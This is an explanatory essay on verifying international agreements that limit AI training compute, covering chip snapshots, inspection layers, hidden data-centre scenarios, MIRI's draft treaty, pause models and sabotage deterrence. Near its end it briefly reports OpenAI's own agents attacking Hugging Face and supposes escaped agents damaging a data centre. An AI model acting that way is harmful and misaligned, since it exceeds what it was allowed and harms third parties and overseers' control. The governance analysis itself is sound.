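An agreement between states to limit training would have to cover unreleased models, which joint tests of public models don't cover. Domestic compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and their government can punish them for lying. Under an agreement between rival states, each would have to confirm the other's figures without trusting its developers, regulators or courts.

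### What an outsider can check

Compute is the easiest thing to check because it depends on equipment that inspectors can count. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks, in buildings that draw megawatts of power and need heavy cooling. The chips also depend on few suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Counting chips also lets inspectors work out the most computation their owner could have done, because 1,000 chips can perform only so many operations in a month.

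Capability tests provide no such ceiling, and inspectors can test only the models that a state shows them. A government could submit last year's model and keep this year's secret. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* they propose limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

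Safeguards are even harder to verify, because a government can switch off a filter as soon as the inspectors leave. A state that wants to use a model for espionage has a strong reason to do so.

Checks on capabilities and safeguards also depend on checks on compute, because inspectors have to know which models exist before they can test the right one. The best evidence of which models exist is a full account of how the chips have been used.

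### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to get that account without showing inspectors a developer's data or models. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) He assumes that a developer might cheat, but only if it could still appear to comply. The scheme has five parts:

1. Chips record what they are doing. At random moments, a chip's firmware, or built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of the weights, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them, and saves it where the owner can't change it. An owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each snapshot, so the timing has to be random.
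2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, called a transcript. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model at regular intervals. The developer first gives inspectors only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one version without revealing the contents.
3. Inspectors compare the snapshots with the transcript. They start from one saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of the training, and see whether they arrive close to the next saved copy. They do this on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. If the transcript is genuine, they can add up the compute and compare it with the agreed limit.
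4. Inspectors examine a random sample of the developer's chips. They match serial numbers, read the saved hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. Governments track each chip from the factory to its owner, so that a developer can't train a model on chips it never declared.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and uses 314 of them for a year on a secret run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. By Shavit's formula, inspectors who check 771 randomly chosen chips a year have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. A secret run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 4,000 chips, and 60 checks would give the same chance. These odds apply only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the permitted part of a run does not show a violation.

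Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could police training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. There are now about 20 million leading AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, so the same assumptions would require roughly double Shavit's estimate, which is still a small workforce compared with the AI chip industry's.

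The technical gaps are more serious. When Shavit wrote, nobody had a proven method for telling a genuine transcript from a forged one. Researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the test, and a state might use more computing power on a forgery than on the run it wanted to hide. AI chips also do other heavy work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware can't reliably distinguish from training. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

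Trust in the chips is a particular problem between the United States and China. A chip's designer approves its firmware, and the leading designers are American. Chinese inspectors would need proof that the chips had no built-in way for American developers to turn off the recording.

### Six independent checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, describes six layers of verification. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state that defeated one would still face the others.

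| Layer | How it works | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common; versions that could withstand a state need research |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | Engineers still have to design or adapt the taps and the analysis |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Fits existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
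| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon; nobody knows how well they would work |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Exists already; hard for third parties to verify |

These checks can expose a hidden run in a known data centre, for example by using power meters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site's power use implies 100 units of computing and its owner has declared work that needs 80. The owner must then explain the other 20. Inspectors can notice this gap without seeing the secret work.

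Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but most of those answers don't yet exist as working equipment. They expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based and device-based layers until engineers make substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mostly on people, including spies. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed for companies could give inspectors some practice, though a company that invites an evaluator in is easier to inspect than a state that is hiding something.

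*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which covers limits on research as well as training, warns that governments could misuse verification tools and that published studies could show evaders what to avoid. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any action that shuts down a data centre. They would also confine inspections to large-scale computing, which protects hobbyists and universities but leaves small hidden sites uninspected.

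### Ten thousand hidden chips

Suppose a state signs an agreement and keeps 10,000 H100s in an undeclared building. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its peak. This is slightly above the range that Epoch AI assumes, so it favours the cheater a little. Together the chips perform:

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10²³ per day

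They reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in about 29 days. They reach 10²⁶, the American one, in about 290.

Inspectors have to find the site, convince their own government and agree on a response before the training run ends. An inspection system that reports every 30 days would be too late to stop a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but inspectors would have more than nine months to stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Finding a run after it ends is worth much less, because the state can copy the finished model to other machines that inspectors have no way to trace.

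The deadline shortens as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the annual improvement in chips' performance per watt at a factor of about 1.6, so a building with the same power supply can also house more computing each year. The table shows how long the hidden site would take to match a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

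| Years from now | Same hidden chips | Newer chips using the same power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 days | 290 days |
| 1 | 96 days | 60 days |
| 2 | 32 days | 13 days |
| 3 | 11 days | 3 days |

If inspectors needed 60 days to find the site and governments needed 30 to act, they would have ample time at first, barely enough after one year and too little after two. Tracking new chips from the factory would keep the cheater to the times in the middle column, since it could use only the chips it had hidden at the start. But only slower progress in training methods could stop those times from shrinking.

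The figure of 10,000 chips is realistic because a site of that size is near the smallest that satellites can find. It draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers on an unusually small building. *How to Catch a GPU* reports a test in which an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. If a state conceals its chips, inspectors can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones are difficult to hide. With 100,000 chips, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days.

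There are enough unexplained chips for this. Public sources identify the corporate owners of 15.7 million of the world's leading AI chips, but not of the other 4.5 million. Researchers could probably trace most of the rest, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million would remain unaccounted for, a hundred times what the example needs. Intelligence agencies may know more.

A cheater could also spread its chips among several buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which developers trained a large model across sites with about a hundredth of the usual network capacity between them. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips they may contain, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. Each measure would put more ordinary computing under surveillance, and a competent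 state might still disguise its traffic.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a critic, Mueller, who considers control of AI computing "at best unrealistic" because it would require control of all distributed computing. This overstates the difficulty for today's largest training runs, which still need more chips than a state can easily hide. But the objection gets stronger as training methods improve.

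### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, respond to this problem by setting very low limits and restricting research. Their draft would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, which they think might be decades.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
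| Training with more than 10²² FLOP, up to those limits | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared and monitored sites |

The ban starts at less than a third of the compute that DeepSeek used for V3's main training run in 2024. Governments would have 120 days to find and declare their clusters and would update the list every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

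A hidden site with 10,000 chips could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in three days, and one with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could do so in 29. The low limit still helps because MIRI estimates that a model just over it would not yet be dangerous. The same 1,000 chips would need another 260 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which would give inspectors more time to find them. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which two other proposals suggest, would be far easier to enforce, since 10,000 hidden chips would take eight years to exceed it, but it would let developers legally build much more powerful models.

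The draft's most unusual provisions would ban research that makes general AI more capable and let medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. Without such limits, better methods might eventually make it possible to train a dangerous model on ordinary home computers, even if compute stayed fixed. Sudden breakthroughs could make this happen sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven on its own. They expect governments to be able to enforce the limits because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

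Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would interview scientists, monitor what they work on, and get supervised access to the code and data for every medium-sized training run. MIRI acknowledges that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. It answers that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict publication of nuclear research, and that a handful of people in control of a superintelligence would be a much greater threat to liberty. This answer will convince people who think superintelligence is close, but those who doubt that would have to accept definite intrusion to guard against a danger they consider uncertain.

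The draft also gives each country a veto, because the American and Chinese inspectors at a site must both approve a training run in writing before it starts. Either government could use this to obstruct the other's medical or industrial models for commercial reasons. The draft allows exemptions for safe uses, but either country could veto those too. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up the American lead and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building, a stage the US–China talks of 2026 have barely reached.

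The draft may also be out of date. In November 2025 it described the limits as technically sufficient if governments adopted them at once. It warned that if a model could already automate much of AI research, governments would have to control the use of finished models as well as the training of new ones. A year later Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. An agreement written now would probably need inspectors to check what data centres do with existing models, which is more intrusive than counting training compute.

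### The shrinking time to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a pause could last before cheating became too tempting. In his example, one country leads another by six months and both stop developing more capable models. If the follower secretly resumed, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed. The leader could use that time to detect the breach and resume its own development.

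But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and compute doubles every six months. After two years, a cheating follower could catch up in 5.7 months, although the gap between the countries' models hasn't changed. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond. In the example, both countries are willing to accept enough monitoring only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months, or until about month 19.

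| Change to the example | The agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries commit to verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

Gan compares this with Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Sixty months is about three times as long as his basic example allows. The dates deserve little confidence, since Gan assumed what each country gains from cooperating and took several other inputs from the AI Futures Project's own judgments. The mechanism is more persuasive. A growing stock of idle or commercial chips makes a sudden breach more dangerous each year, which implies that a long pause needs a limit on chips as well as on training.

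In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chip controls could therefore make an agreement easier for Washington to accept but harder for Beijing, which would have to worry about how far ahead the Americans could get by cheating. Gan fixes China's time to respond to such a breach at 12 months, so his example doesn't show whether a large American lead would help the agreement overall.

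### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang doubt that rivals would keep such an agreement. They argue that militaries want exactly the abilities a moratorium would ban, and that each side would continue in secret unless it feared force. They suggest that states can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give its owner dominance or escape control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

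The threats range from spying to war. A state might start by reading a rival's internal messages, then secretly corrupt training data or weights so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power. Missile strikes would come later, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, a state probably could not protect itself. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

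In the two-developer game, sabotage would lower the payoff from racing while the other developer holds back, as a fine does. Unlike a fine, sabotage doesn't require a government above both players, because either rival can threaten it.

However, a state can deter a rival's project only if it learns that the project is dangerous before it succeeds, and Shavit notes that beneficial and harmful training runs use the same hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes little more than an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. They add that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. This is reasonable for large American projects in 2025, but it depends on companies remaining easy to hack. Anthropic's framework recommends that developers protect their most dangerous models against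 most states. If developers succeeded, rivals would know less about those models and might attack on weaker evidence. Spies would also have to find a hidden site before anyone could sabotage it.

The other obvious danger is escalation. A cyberattack on a power station can look like the start of a war, and the victim may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on which responses are more serious than others, put data centres far from cities and leave ordinary consumer services alone. They also want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need to use missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threat of sabotage alone might lead countries to police themselves, but also how they might carry out increasingly serious attacks.

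These precautions would reduce the risk, but keeping an attack secret weakens its deterrent effect. An attack that looks like a software fault is unlikely to provoke a war, but the victim does not learn from it where the limit lies. An open attack would make the limit clear, at much greater risk. The victim might also blame the wrong party. OpenAI needed several days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If escaped agents damaged a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing could easily take it for deliberate sabotage.

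Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have built much more capable models, so any existing threat of sabotage has left developers a great deal of room to race. This doesn't refute the theory, because other governments may not have seen these projects as bids for dominance.

MAIM, the standoff proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, isn't meant to last for decades. The paper predicts that fear of sabotage will push states towards openness and verification, so MAIM would eventually need many of the same inspections as a treaty. It could still help enforce one. The analysis in *How to Catch a GPU* ends when a violation is discovered, but inspections can deter a state only if discovery has consequences.

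### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for a numerical limit that rivals couldn't at first verify. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974, agreeing not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for the limits they propose because it hindered the development of larger warheads.

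The treaty entered into force only in 1990. Until then, both governments said they would respect the limit, but American officials repeatedly suspected that Soviet tests exceeded it. They estimated yields from seismic waves, which travel differently through the rock at the two countries' test sites, so the same reading could imply different yields. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site. A new protocol in 1990 provided for on-site measurements and inspections, and both countries ratified the treaty.

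This history is encouraging. Rivals can keep to a limit for years before they have good ways to check it, and a joint experiment can help settle a technical dispute that accusations can't. In an AI equivalent, each country could let the other's experts try out power sensors and transcript checks at one data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes of this kind, along with teams that try to defeat the equipment.

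The comparison fails in several respects. Seismometers around the world can detect a large underground explosion, but a distant observer cannot reliably distinguish a training run from other computing. Governments carried out the nuclear tests themselves and had no customers for them, whereas private companies train AI models and would lose sales under a limit. A 160-kiloton test would also have changed little, because both countries already had much larger warheads, but one successful secret training run could produce a model that its owner can copy without limit.

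The treaty's limit also did not become outdated during 16 years of argument, because a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a limit on training compute would have to fall to a ninth of its original level after two years to cover equally capable models.
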